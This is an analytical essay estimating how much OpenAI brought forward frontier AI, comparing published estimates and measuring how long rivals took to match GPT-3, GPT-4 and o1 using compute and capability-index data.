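# How far OpenAI brought forward frontier AI: the estimates and how they are made

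## What the question asks, and the answers given so far

Since the end of 2022, a handful of people have estimated how much sooner advanced AI arrived, or will arrive, because of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Their estimates differ widely. The lowest came from Paul Christiano, who until early 2021 ran a team at OpenAI on alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In a comment under his own essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he guessed that if OpenAI had simply not launched ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) would come one to four weeks later. A few months after that, a commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed that without OpenAI's early bets, the world would have waited another three to seven years for something like ChatGPT. The commenter was replying to Andrew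 Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, a post that asked for less vilification of OpenAI.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years".

The estimates range from four weeks to seven years, a factor of about ninety. Much of that gap comes from people answering different questions, so the terms must be defined carefully before the numbers are useful.

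Most people who ask this question are concerned about safety. If people need time to learn how to control very capable AI, then a company that shortens that time does harm, which any good it does has to outweigh. Christiano's essay was a defence against this charge. He had worked on a training method later used in ChatGPT, and critics argued that it had sped up the whole field by making chatbots commercially viable. Chollet has a different complaint. He thinks today's language models are a detour, and that OpenAI led everyone to take it.

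### OpenAI's releases

Five dated events come up again and again in the estimates.

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory.
- May 2020: OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text) with 175 billion parameters, which could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt.
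- November 2022: OpenAI put ChatGPT online, a free chat service running on a successor to GPT-3 that the company had tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model whose technical details it kept secret.
- September 2024: OpenAI released a first version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers; 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* counts o1 and its successor o3 as the first "reasoning models".

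OpenAI's stated mission, which Altman repeats in *Ten years*, is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. So it is fair to measure the company by AGI, though most of the firmer evidence concerns the models on the list.

OpenAI's main rivals were Google and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google has owned since 2014 and that worked separately from Google's own AI teams until 2023. Meta was also a rival, as was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. By December 2020, DeepMind had built Gopher, a better large language model (LLM) than GPT-3, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarizes a research project by Ben Cottier on how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to others. David Manheim's *How OpenAI - and Sam Altman - Fumbled the Biggest Tech Lead in History* therefore goes too far in describing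 OpenAI as "effectively alone in the LLM space through 2021". But DeepMind published nothing about Gopher for another year, so OpenAI did look more alone from outside than it was.

### Counterfactual advance and observed lag

People want to know the *counterfactual advance*, which is the date some milestone would have come without OpenAI, or without one of its actions, minus the date it did come.

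$$A = T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{actual}}$$

The milestone can be any event with a date, such as the first model as good as GPT-3, the first popular chatbot, or AGI. *A* is positive if OpenAI brought the milestone forward. Chollet's answer amounts to an *A* of minus five to minus ten years.

Nobody can observe $T_{\text{without}}$. For AGI there is no agreed $T_{\text{actual}}$ either, so Christiano's one to four weeks is a difference between two unknown dates. It is possible to estimate the difference without knowing either date, just as a driver can judge that a detour adds ten minutes without knowing when the journey will end. But no later event can prove such an estimate right or wrong, because $T_{\text{without}}$ will remain unknown.

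The *observed lag* is the time between an OpenAI model and the first model from another developer that equals it. It can be measured from the record once we decide which tests make two models equal, and whether to date a model from when its developer finished it or when the public heard of it. For Gopher, those two dates are a year apart. The observed lag can easily be mistaken for the counterfactual advance.

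In a hypothetical case, Lab X publishes a new kind of model in January 2030. Lab Y has been working on other approaches and would have built such a model on its own in January 2033. Instead, its researchers read X's paper, see that the approach works, drop their other projects and match the model in January 2031. The observed lag is 12 months, but the counterfactual advance is 36 months, because without X nobody would have had such a model before 2033. The lag is much shorter than the advance it was supposed to measure because Y copied X.

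Now suppose that Y was never racing. It ignores X's paper and reaches the same level in July 2032, more or less by accident, while doing other work. Suppose also that a third lab, Z, was six months from finishing an equal model when X published, but cancelled the project because renting X's model was cheaper. The lag grows to 30 months, but the counterfactual advance is only 6 months, because without X, Z would have finished its model in July 2030.

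When the same rival comes first in both histories, the two quantities stand in a simple relation:

$$A = L + S$$

Here *L* is the observed lag and *S* is the time by which the first lab's example sped up the rival. In the story of the copying lab, 36 = 12 + 24. The relation does not hold in the story with Lab Z, where the lab that would have come first never appears in the record.

GPT-3 seems closer to the copying story. According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, and lacked only the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful. Once they learned this from GPT-3, they built their own. How soon they would have realized it by themselves is much harder to estimate, and much of the disagreement is about this.

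### Three choices behind every number

Anyone who estimates *A* has to choose what to remove from history, which milestone to date, and what to assume everyone else would have done in the altered history. People often make these choices without saying so.

The removal can be very large or very small. Removing the whole organisation also removes GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1, and presumably Anthropic, at least in the form it took. Removing only the launch of ChatGPT changes much less, because OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3 for two years and GPT-4 was a few months off. Christiano expected that, even without ChatGPT, the public would have noticed by around the release of GPT-4 how good language models had become. An estimate of weeks is about what one would expect for so small a removal, and it tells us little about a world without OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and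 argued for a larger figure in the same thread, mentioned the wider case only to call the existence of OpenAI "hard to disentangle from the rest" of the influences on AI investment.

The LessWrong commenter's counterfactual falls in between, removing two decisions, the bet on scaling up GPT-2 (GPT-3's predecessor) and the investment in RLHF. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) includes a narrower estimate, which covers only the effect of other laboratories knowing that GPT-3 existed. In the matching history, OpenAI trains GPT-3 but keeps it secret. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most extreme change. It describes a world in which nobody outside science fiction took AGI seriously, which alters DeepMind's history as well as OpenAI's. People in that world learn about language models in the spring of 2025, roughly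 two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The essay presents this as a plausible story, and there is no way to tell how much of the delay comes from the change to OpenAI's history.

The choice of milestone matters as much. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying at a conference in October 2025 that in a different world Google would have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". In a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he put it at about nine months. Both remarks are about a product, not AGI. They should not be compared directly with Christiano's weeks, because a chatbot that comes nine months early need not bring AGI nine months early. The LessWrong comment does not separate the two milestones. It dates the arrival of ChatGPT-like abilities and then counts the same three to seven years as time lost before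 AGI.

Even a single project can use the same number for two different milestones. Cottier estimates that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's own work on large language models by six months. In the project's summary, six months is how long it would have taken any other developer to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it (regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power) if OpenAI had not published the papers. In the notation above, the first figure is *S*, which is added to the observed lag, while the second is close to *A*. Confusing them can therefore produce an error as large as the lag.

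The remaining choice is what to assume about everyone else's behaviour. I would guess it affects the answer more than the other two, if only because there is so little evidence on it.

The simplest assumption is that, without OpenAI, its rivals would have done exactly what they did, on the same dates. The counterfactual advance then equals the observed lag. This assumption is hard to believe because the rivals plainly reacted to OpenAI. A better one is that they would have followed the plans they held before they heard of OpenAI's results, which requires evidence about those plans. One can also assume that OpenAI's researchers and investors would have gone to other companies, making some rivals stronger than they really were.

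*Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, part of Cottier's project, defines multiple discovery as two developers independently arriving at the same idea or result. Where this is common, removing one developer delays progress only a little. Cottier doubted that it played much part in the spread of models like GPT-3.

Christiano and Habryka's disagreement here extends beyond AI. Christiano said that he thinks fundamentals matter more, while Habryka sees events as more contingent and random. If the fundamentals (cheaper computing, more researchers, known techniques) drive progress, then somebody fills most gaps quickly and *A* stays small for almost any removal. The LessWrong commenter's estimate of three to seven years can be right only if events are more contingent, so that few organisations could have made OpenAI's bets and fewer still would have made them.

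### The main estimates

Nearly all of these numbers are quick judgments. Christiano prefaced his by saying he hadn't thought about it much, and the LessWrong commenter called three to seven years "just my eyeballing" and asked for better estimates. Chollet's figure is a remark from a long interview about something else. Pichai knows Google's plans better than any outsider, but he has a reason to make the gap look small. Only Cottier's two figures come from a research project, which took roughly 500 hours and had input from about 30 experts. He warned that many of its conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The ranges in brackets after his figures are 90% confidence intervals; the other ranges are given as people stated them.

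| Who, where and when | Taken out of history | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, forum comment, 2023 | Launch of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks earlier |
| Habryka, forum comment, 2023 | Launch of ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks earlier |
| Cottier, research report, December 2022 | Rivals' knowledge of GPT-3 | DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models | 6 months earlier (1–18) |
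| Cottier, same report | Nothing specific: GPT-3's date against the date experts would have expected | A model like GPT-3 | 11 months earlier (5–17) |
| Pichai, on stage, October 2025 (NDTV) | ChatGPT coming first | Google's chatbot | "Maybe a few months" |
| Pichai, podcast, 2026 (Cheeky Pint) | ChatGPT coming first | Google's chatbot | About 9 months |
| LessWrong commenter, 2023 | The bet on GPT-3 and the investment in RLHF | ChatGPT-like abilities | 3–7 years earlier |
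| Chollet, podcast, June 2024 (Patel) | OpenAI's influence on the field | AGI | 5–10 years *later* |

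## How long rivals took to match GPT-3

Among the people in the table above, only Ben Cottier compared rival models one by one. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, as a fellow at Rethink Priorities. He built a database of large language models and studied nine closely, including GPT-3. For each of the nine, he recorded or guessed when the developer finished training it, what the training cost and how the model compared with GPT-3.

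Few developers helped him, though he got some answers from people who had worked on DeepMind's Gopher and on two openly developed models. For the rest he relied on papers, press releases and other experts. His 90% intervals for when each model was finished are about a month wide for the best documented models, such as Gopher, and up to eight months wide for others.

### What counted as a match

Cottier defines a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense text-predicting model trained with at least $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and enough data to roughly follow the known scaling laws. A dense model uses its whole network on every piece of text, whereas some other designs use only part of it at a time. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, so a rival could qualify with about a third as much compute.

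Seven of the nine models qualified as GPT-3-like, according to Rethink Priorities. The other two were PanGu-alpha, from a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI. Cottier kept both because they looked like failed attempts at a GPT-3-like model.

He used compute as a stand-in for ability because developers had tested their models on different tasks, and several of the models worked mainly in Chinese or Korean. Compute is only a rough measure, since a developer can waste it, so he also judged whether each model was better than, similar to or worse than GPT-3, generally with about 80% confidence.

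He was surer about Gopher, at 90%. It had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and DeepMind used nearly twice as much compute to train it. DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the best previous result on 100 tasks, 81% of those tested, and GPT-3 was among the models it was compared with. The two papers present results differently, which makes an exact comparison hard, but nobody seems to dispute that Gopher was the stronger model.

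OPT-175B is a more doubtful match. Meta built it to copy GPT-3, and Cottier counted a copy as successful if it came within 2% of the original on the benchmarks (standard tests) that both developers had run. Over 14 shared benchmarks OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average, so it only just passed. He had chosen 2% partly because Meta's paper, *OPT* (2022), describes the model as "comparable to GPT-3", so the test relied in part on Meta's assessment of its own model. Readers of the study then told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse, despite the similar scores. Cottier replied that if he were starting again he probably would not class it as a successful replication.

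Excluding OPT-175B lengthens the lag by only two or three months. The first widely available model of GPT-3's standard would then be BLOOM, which the open collaboration BigScience finished in July 2022, or GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced that August.

### Training, publication or release

Cottier himself gives the lags of 7 and 23 months in the table below. The others follow from his dates.

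| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-3 (October 2019, a guess) | DeepMind finishes training Gopher (December 2020) | 14 |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3 (May 2020) | DeepMind finishes training Gopher (December 2020) | 7 |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3 (May 2020) | AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, announces Jurassic-1-Jumbo (August 2021) | 15 |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3 (May 2020) | DeepMind publishes Gopher (December 2021) | 19 |
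| OpenAI publishes GPT-3 (May 2020) | Meta opens OPT-175B to researchers (May 2022) | 23 |

The table lists Jurassic-1-Jumbo because it was the first publicly announced model that Cottier judged, with reasonable confidence, to be similar to GPT-3. The South Korean company Naver had announced a large Korean-language model, HyperClova, three months earlier, but he gave only even odds that it was as powerful as GPT-3.

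The rows differ largely because of when the labs decided to publish. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before its paper came out. He allowed three months for testing the model and writing the paper, so OpenAI held the paper back for about four. DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020 and published its paper a year later. If testing and writing also took three months, DeepMind held the paper back for nine.

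Because of these delays, GPT-3 and Gopher were announced 19 months apart, although the models themselves were 14 months apart. DeepMind waited nine extra months to announce Gopher, which lengthened the apparent gap, and OpenAI waited four extra months to announce GPT-3, which shortened it.

Both labs seem to have waited partly out of caution. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher and the Gopher paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to limit the spread of things that could do harm. Cottier supposed that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason. An OpenAI employee told Toby Shevlane, a researcher who studied how AI labs publish, that delaying the GPT-3 paper was one thing the company could do about the risks of AGI. The employee added, "But it's months, it doesn't really count."

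Which row to use depends on the question. The right measure of OpenAI's lead at the frontier is the gap between training dates, which is 14 months if the guess about October 2019 is correct. The much-quoted seven months is how long DeepMind took to match GPT-3 after it became public. Cottier called this an unusually fast catch-up for so large a leap and warned against generalising from it.

The 23-month lag is about access to model weights. OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 through an API, a connection by which one program sends requests to another, but did not release the weights. OPT-175B was the first comparable model whose weights researchers elsewhere could get, and they had to apply for them. DeepMind and Google both had better models by then, so this lag is very weak evidence about the frontier.

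### From the lag to the counterfactual advance

When Cottier posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader said she was much less interested in the lags than in how much sooner these other projects happened because of GPT-3's release. He pointed her to his six-month estimate for DeepMind and Google, which is *S* in the previous section.

The main argument that OpenAI caused some speed-up is Rethink Priorities' point that both labs had the means and lacked only the insight. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but she was unsure that building such a model would have been a priority. An unnamed researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. The researcher said others had been training ever larger models, but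 not everyone could see that size mattered most.

Irving's evidence is the most direct, because he had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He said that people at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards for alignment research, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind's paper also calls Gopher "inspired by OpenAI's pioneering work on GPT-3".

So DeepMind was already working toward such a model when GPT-3 appeared, and the explanation that a lab lacked only the insight fits Google better. The dates support this, since Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months after GPT-3's publication to produce a better model, PaLM, while DeepMind took seven. Yet he gives one figure for the speed-up at both companies. A smaller speed-up for DeepMind and a larger one for Google would fit his evidence better. DeepMind's figure matters most here because DeepMind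 produced a better model first.

Cottier reached the six months by adjusting his estimate that GPT-3 had come 11 months early, not by calculating it from these statements. The 11-month estimate rests mostly on trends in training compute. He lowered it because Turc had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no surprise, and because the trends did not fully reflect the big labs' growing interest in language models since 2018. He also widened the interval, because he had "almost no knowledge" of what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

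That last admission matters most, and the interval of 1 to 18 months reflects it fairly. The interval runs from GPT-3 saving DeepMind and Google only a month to saving them a year and a half.

Cottier also could not tell what had persuaded DeepMind's managers. It might have been the paper, rumours between labs before the paper, or the excitement that followed. OpenAI had written the paper to avoid hype and did not publish the blog post that usually goes with a major result. For about six weeks after the paper came out, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, after people with early access to the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. If these examples convinced DeepMind's managers, a world in which OpenAI published the paper but gave nobody access would look much like a world without GPT-3, at least for a while.

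The counterfactual advance is the lag plus the speed-up, or *A* = *L* + *S*. The lag between the training dates of GPT-3 and Gopher is 14 months, and adding Cottier's six-month speed-up gives an advance of 20 months. His interval for *S* gives a range of 15 to 32 months, which does not allow for error in the guess about when OpenAI finished GPT-3. This calculation takes the milestone to be the existence anywhere of a trained model of GPT-3's standard, and it assumes that DeepMind would still have been first. If the lag is measured from GPT-3's publication instead, the advance is 7 + 6 = 13 months. That is close to the 11 months by which GPT-3 beat expectations, but the agreement does not confirm either figure, because Cottier derived the six from the 11.

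Cottier's other six-month estimate is for how long anyone else would have needed to discover such a model or its scaling laws without OpenAI's papers. It does not fit this arithmetic. Six months from May 2020 is November, but DeepMind finished Gopher in December, even with GPT-3 to spur it on. Read literally, the estimate implies that a rival would have arrived a month sooner without OpenAI's papers than any rival did with them, although he wrote that DeepMind would certainly not have been earlier.

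The most likely explanation is that he reused his figure for the speed-up, since he says this estimate is based on it and equal to it. His estimate is consistent with Gopher's timing if the six months come on top of the time Gopher took, or if rediscovering the scaling laws would be enough without building the model.

### Choice and ability

All of this assumes that the date a rival matched GPT-3 reflects the rival's ability, but often the date reflects only what the rival wanted to do.

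OPT-175B is the clearest example of a late start. Meta took 78 days from the start of the project to produce a trained model, including 33 days of training. It finished the model in January 2022 and published it in May. Roughly 17 of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B had therefore passed before Meta began. Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of published training code caused two weeks of delay, so secrecy about methods explains little of the wait.

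In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta AI said it built the model because only a few well-funded labs had full access to models of this kind, which was holding back research on the models' faults. If OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights in 2020, Meta would have had much less reason to build a copy. The 23-month gap therefore depends partly on OpenAI's release policy, and it doesn't show when Meta would have built such a model if OpenAI had never existed.

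Cottier found only one other explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, by EleutherAI. He counted nine GPT-3-like models that came before OPT-175B, but their developers had all departed from GPT-3 by making the model larger, using another language or training more efficiently. These teams could probably have copied GPT-3, but a copy would have given them little new to publish or sell. Counting only replications would therefore badly understate how many developers had caught up.

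Google was also slow more by choice than for lack of ability. Cottier attributed this to a belief at Google that scaling up language models was not very interesting. Unlike DeepMind's head start, this suggests that a model like GPT-3 might have taken much longer to appear without OpenAI. A rival that is able to build such a model but not interested in doing so may wait a long time, and its budget and staff list won't show when it would have changed its mind.

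EleutherAI was founded to replicate GPT-3 but did not have enough chips. Its model GPT-NeoX-20B, finished in January 2022, had 20 billion parameters and was clearly weaker than GPT-3. The group published the settings, the data and finally the model itself. Most members worked part-time, and a cloud company, CoreWeave, lent them chips for free in exchange for testing its hardware. Sid Black, who did the largest share of the work, first told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. He later put the chance that they had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier estimated the group's chance of succeeding by February 2022, given enough compute, at more than 20% in one part of the study and 65% in another.

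EleutherAI's lag therefore came from a lack of money. GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million, by Cottier's estimate, and Meta's cost about $1.7 million two years later. Newer chips made most of the difference, and they would presumably have arrived even without GPT-3. Without OpenAI, training such a model would still have become cheaper every year, and more organisations could have afforded to try it on a hunch. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's absence would have caused a very long delay, but it is not decisive. Cheap computing does not by itself make anyone want to train a large language model, and some of the know-how that helped later teams came from work that GPT-3 had inspired.

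A hidden rival, like Lab Z in the previous section, may also have had a similar model nearly ready in May 2020 and kept quiet to avoid looking second. Cottier thought this less than 50% likely, because such a developer would probably have improved its model and published within six months, and nobody did. But his own account of Gopher weakens this argument, since DeepMind kept that model to itself for a year after finishing it. One senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that it was stressful to hold back GPT-3 when another lab might publish first, though Cottier could not tell how justified this fear was.

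Finally, these lags are for GPT-3 alone, and other models have spread at different speeds. One reader recalled that developers had replicated GPT-2 faster. Cottier pointed out that GPT-3 needed about a hundred times as much compute and that OpenAI had released no smaller versions of it to build on. Another reader noted that much smaller companies had quickly matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. One of the rival generators, Stable Diffusion, used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, on chips about six times as efficient, so Cottier roughly estimated that it cost about 36 times less to train. When a reader asked how much his broader conclusions depended on choosing GPT-3, he guessed that his probabilities would change by 20 percentage points on average if the case didn't generalise.

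## How long rivals took to match GPT-4 and o1

Cottier had to compare models mainly by training compute. The evidence is better for GPT-4 and its successors, because outside groups have run the same tests on most of the important models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines such results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In 2026 Epoch used the index to work out how long each leading model had stayed ahead. GPT-4 led for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

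### From many tests to one score

No single benchmark covers these years. Later models all do well on the school-level maths problems that once separated good models from bad, and GPT-4 would have failed most of the questions that separate models now. Epoch's method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, relies on item response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

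$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50%), and $a_b$ is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 140, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Epoch works backwards from the scores to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce all of them most closely. It can then compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks each was tested on.

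The formula fixes only the distances between models, so Epoch had to choose two reference points. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. On this scale the original GPT-4 scores 125.8 and o1 scores 142.7.

A single score can hide differences between skills, since a rival may match a model at mathematics and still be well behind it at programming. Scores for older models are also less certain because fewer benchmarks cover them. GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 121 to 133. Epoch gives no public scores for models from before 2023, so the index can't be used to check the GPT-3 lag. Based on provisional scores, Epoch thinks it unlikely that any earlier model led for as long as GPT-4. That view is hard to reconcile with the 15 months between the announcements of GPT-3 and Jurassic-1-Jumbo.

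### Time at the top is not the lag

Epoch measures a model's lead as the number of days between its release, when it outscored all earlier models, and the release of the next model to do the same. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models, including Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

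The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times", but roughly half of those changes were one OpenAI model overtaking another, and these don't show how quickly rivals caught up.

The observed lag ends only when another developer's model gets an equal or higher score. In the table below, the days at the top are Epoch's published figures, and the lags are calculated from its scores and release dates.

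| OpenAI model | Released | Days at the top | First equal or better model from another developer | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind), 25 March 2025 | 98 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind), 18 November 2025 | 161 |
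| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind), 18 November 2025 | 103 |

The correction makes no difference for GPT-4 and o1, because rivals ended both leads, but it does for later models. GPT-5 led for only 61 days because OpenAI then released GPT-5 Pro. No other company matched GPT-5 for 103 days, slightly longer than rivals took to match o1. The decline from GPT-4's year-long lead to today's leads of a few weeks is therefore less steep than the median of seven weeks suggests.

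The o3-pro figure is the least reliable in the table. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 29 days after o3-pro, and it scored 147.1 against o3-pro's 148.0. When Epoch measures leads, any higher score makes a new leader, but its comparison of American and Chinese models counts two models as equal if they are within one point. By that rule, o3-pro's lag falls from 161 days to 29. The lag for o1 falls from 98 days to 69, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of it in February 2025. The other three lags stay the same. Requiring a new leader to be better by a statistically significant margin would lengthen several of the leads.

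The 352-day figure for GPT-4 is also less exact than it looks. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only one point, and OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points below the March original. The index has no score for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. If that model was better than GPT-4, then GPT-4 led for closer to eight months, though rivals still needed about a year to match it.

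Without OpenAI, there would probably have been no Anthropic and so no Claude 3 Opus. The next developer to pass GPT-4 on the index was Google DeepMind, with the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro it released on 14 May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. It had announced the model in February, but that version has no score. If the February version could already pass GPT-4, the lag was 11 months. Either way, the lag stays around a year, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic.

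When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, ChatGPT had been online for three and a half months, and other companies had strong reasons to catch up quickly. The time they took to match GPT-4 is therefore better evidence of their ability than the time they took to match GPT-3, which depended partly on how much they wanted to.

### o1-preview and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI introduced its reasoning models on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which scores slightly higher on the index. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model with open weights, so anyone can download it.

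*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, measures the gap between these models using 17 separate benchmarks rather than one combined score. The team set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. They then measured the time from when the first closed model (one that people can use only through its developer's service) crossed a threshold to when the first open model did. On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and R1 was the first open model to cross the same one. The gap in each of these cases is 4.3 months.

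The index also gives 130 days, but this is weak confirmation because both methods count the days between the same two releases and draw heavily on the same collection of test results. The shared result shows only that R1 was good enough to count as a match under both methods.

A third comparison, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), contradicts even that result. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves and chose them to suit the period, including competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They scaled the results so that the best model of the period scored 100. R1 started 12 points behind OpenAI, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The choice of tests therefore roughly doubles the estimate of how long an open model needed to catch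 up.

Closed models also count as rivals when estimating OpenAI's effect. Google DeepMind's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro passed even the full o1 on the index six and a half months after o1-preview came out. A fair range for the o1-preview lag is therefore about four to six and a half months, with the low end based on R1.

R1 may also have matched o1 unusually quickly. The WeirdML team found that the gap between closed and open models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Cottier gave a similar warning about Gopher, and in both cases the best-known example of catching up is one of the fastest.

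### Forward-looking and backward-looking gaps

A claim that one group of developers is "six months behind" another can mean that the follower will need six months to reach the leader's present level (the forward-looking gap) or that the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago (the backward-looking gap).

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both gaps for July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. A preliminary ECI estimate put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March of that year, so the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, the blogger extended the trend in Chinese scores to the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The trend reached that level in March 2027, which gives a gap of 11 months. Extending Moonshot's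 own trend instead gave 8.6 months.

The forward-looking figure is about twice the backward-looking one, although both describe the same competition in the same summer. Past data are enough to calculate the backward-looking gap, but the other remains a forecast until the follower matches the leader's level from that summer.

Measuring the counterfactual advance requires a forward-looking gap, which starts when OpenAI reaches the milestone. The lags for GPT-4 and o1 are gaps of this kind, and they involve no forecast because rivals have since closed them. Most published figures on the distance between today's developers are backward-looking and leave out any lead that nobody has yet closed. If the leader is pulling away, using these figures to estimate how long the world would have to wait without it will usually give too short a time.

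Many of these figures also cover only some rivals. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. Epoch found that open models lagged by an average of only 3.5 months up to autumn 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. That study counted a statistical tie as catching up, and it included Meta's Llama 3.1, which matched the best closed model for a time.

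The more recent estimate from *How far behind are open models?* is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. The team suspects that developers of open models train them to do well on the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data.

The lags of Chinese and open models are an upper limit on the lag that matters for estimating OpenAI's effect, which is the time the first rival took to catch up. That rival has usually been another American company with a closed model, so a Chinese or open model's lag corresponds to a world without OpenAI and several other laboratories.

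### What the release dates leave out

The lags above are measured from release to release, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 long before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days, which means OpenAI had the trained model in August 2022, nearly 19 months before Claude 3 Opus came out. Anthropic must also have finished Claude 3 Opus some time before releasing it, and subtracting that delay from the 19 months gives the gap between the two trained models. If Anthropic took four months, for example, the gap was about 15 months, close to the 14 between GPT-3 and Gopher.

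Followers also benefited from knowing that a model as good as GPT-4 was possible. Once it was on sale, they could study its answers and even train their own models on them, which is known as distillation. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out how and copy it. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has several times traced distillation of its models to Chinese laboratories, but that nobody outside knows how much it helped them. We count all this help in *S*, the speed-up that we add to the observed lag. Cottier made a rough estimate of *S* for GPT-3, but nobody seems to have made one as careful for GPT-4 or o1.

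The main reason to expect a small *S* for o1 is that rivals may already have been building reasoning models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute by mid-2024, a few months before o1-preview. Test-time compute is the computing a model does while it answers, and o1's central idea is to use more of it. If they are right, the idea did not depend on OpenAI by then. But a company can publish research on an idea without committing its best model to it, as Google did with large language models before GPT-3.

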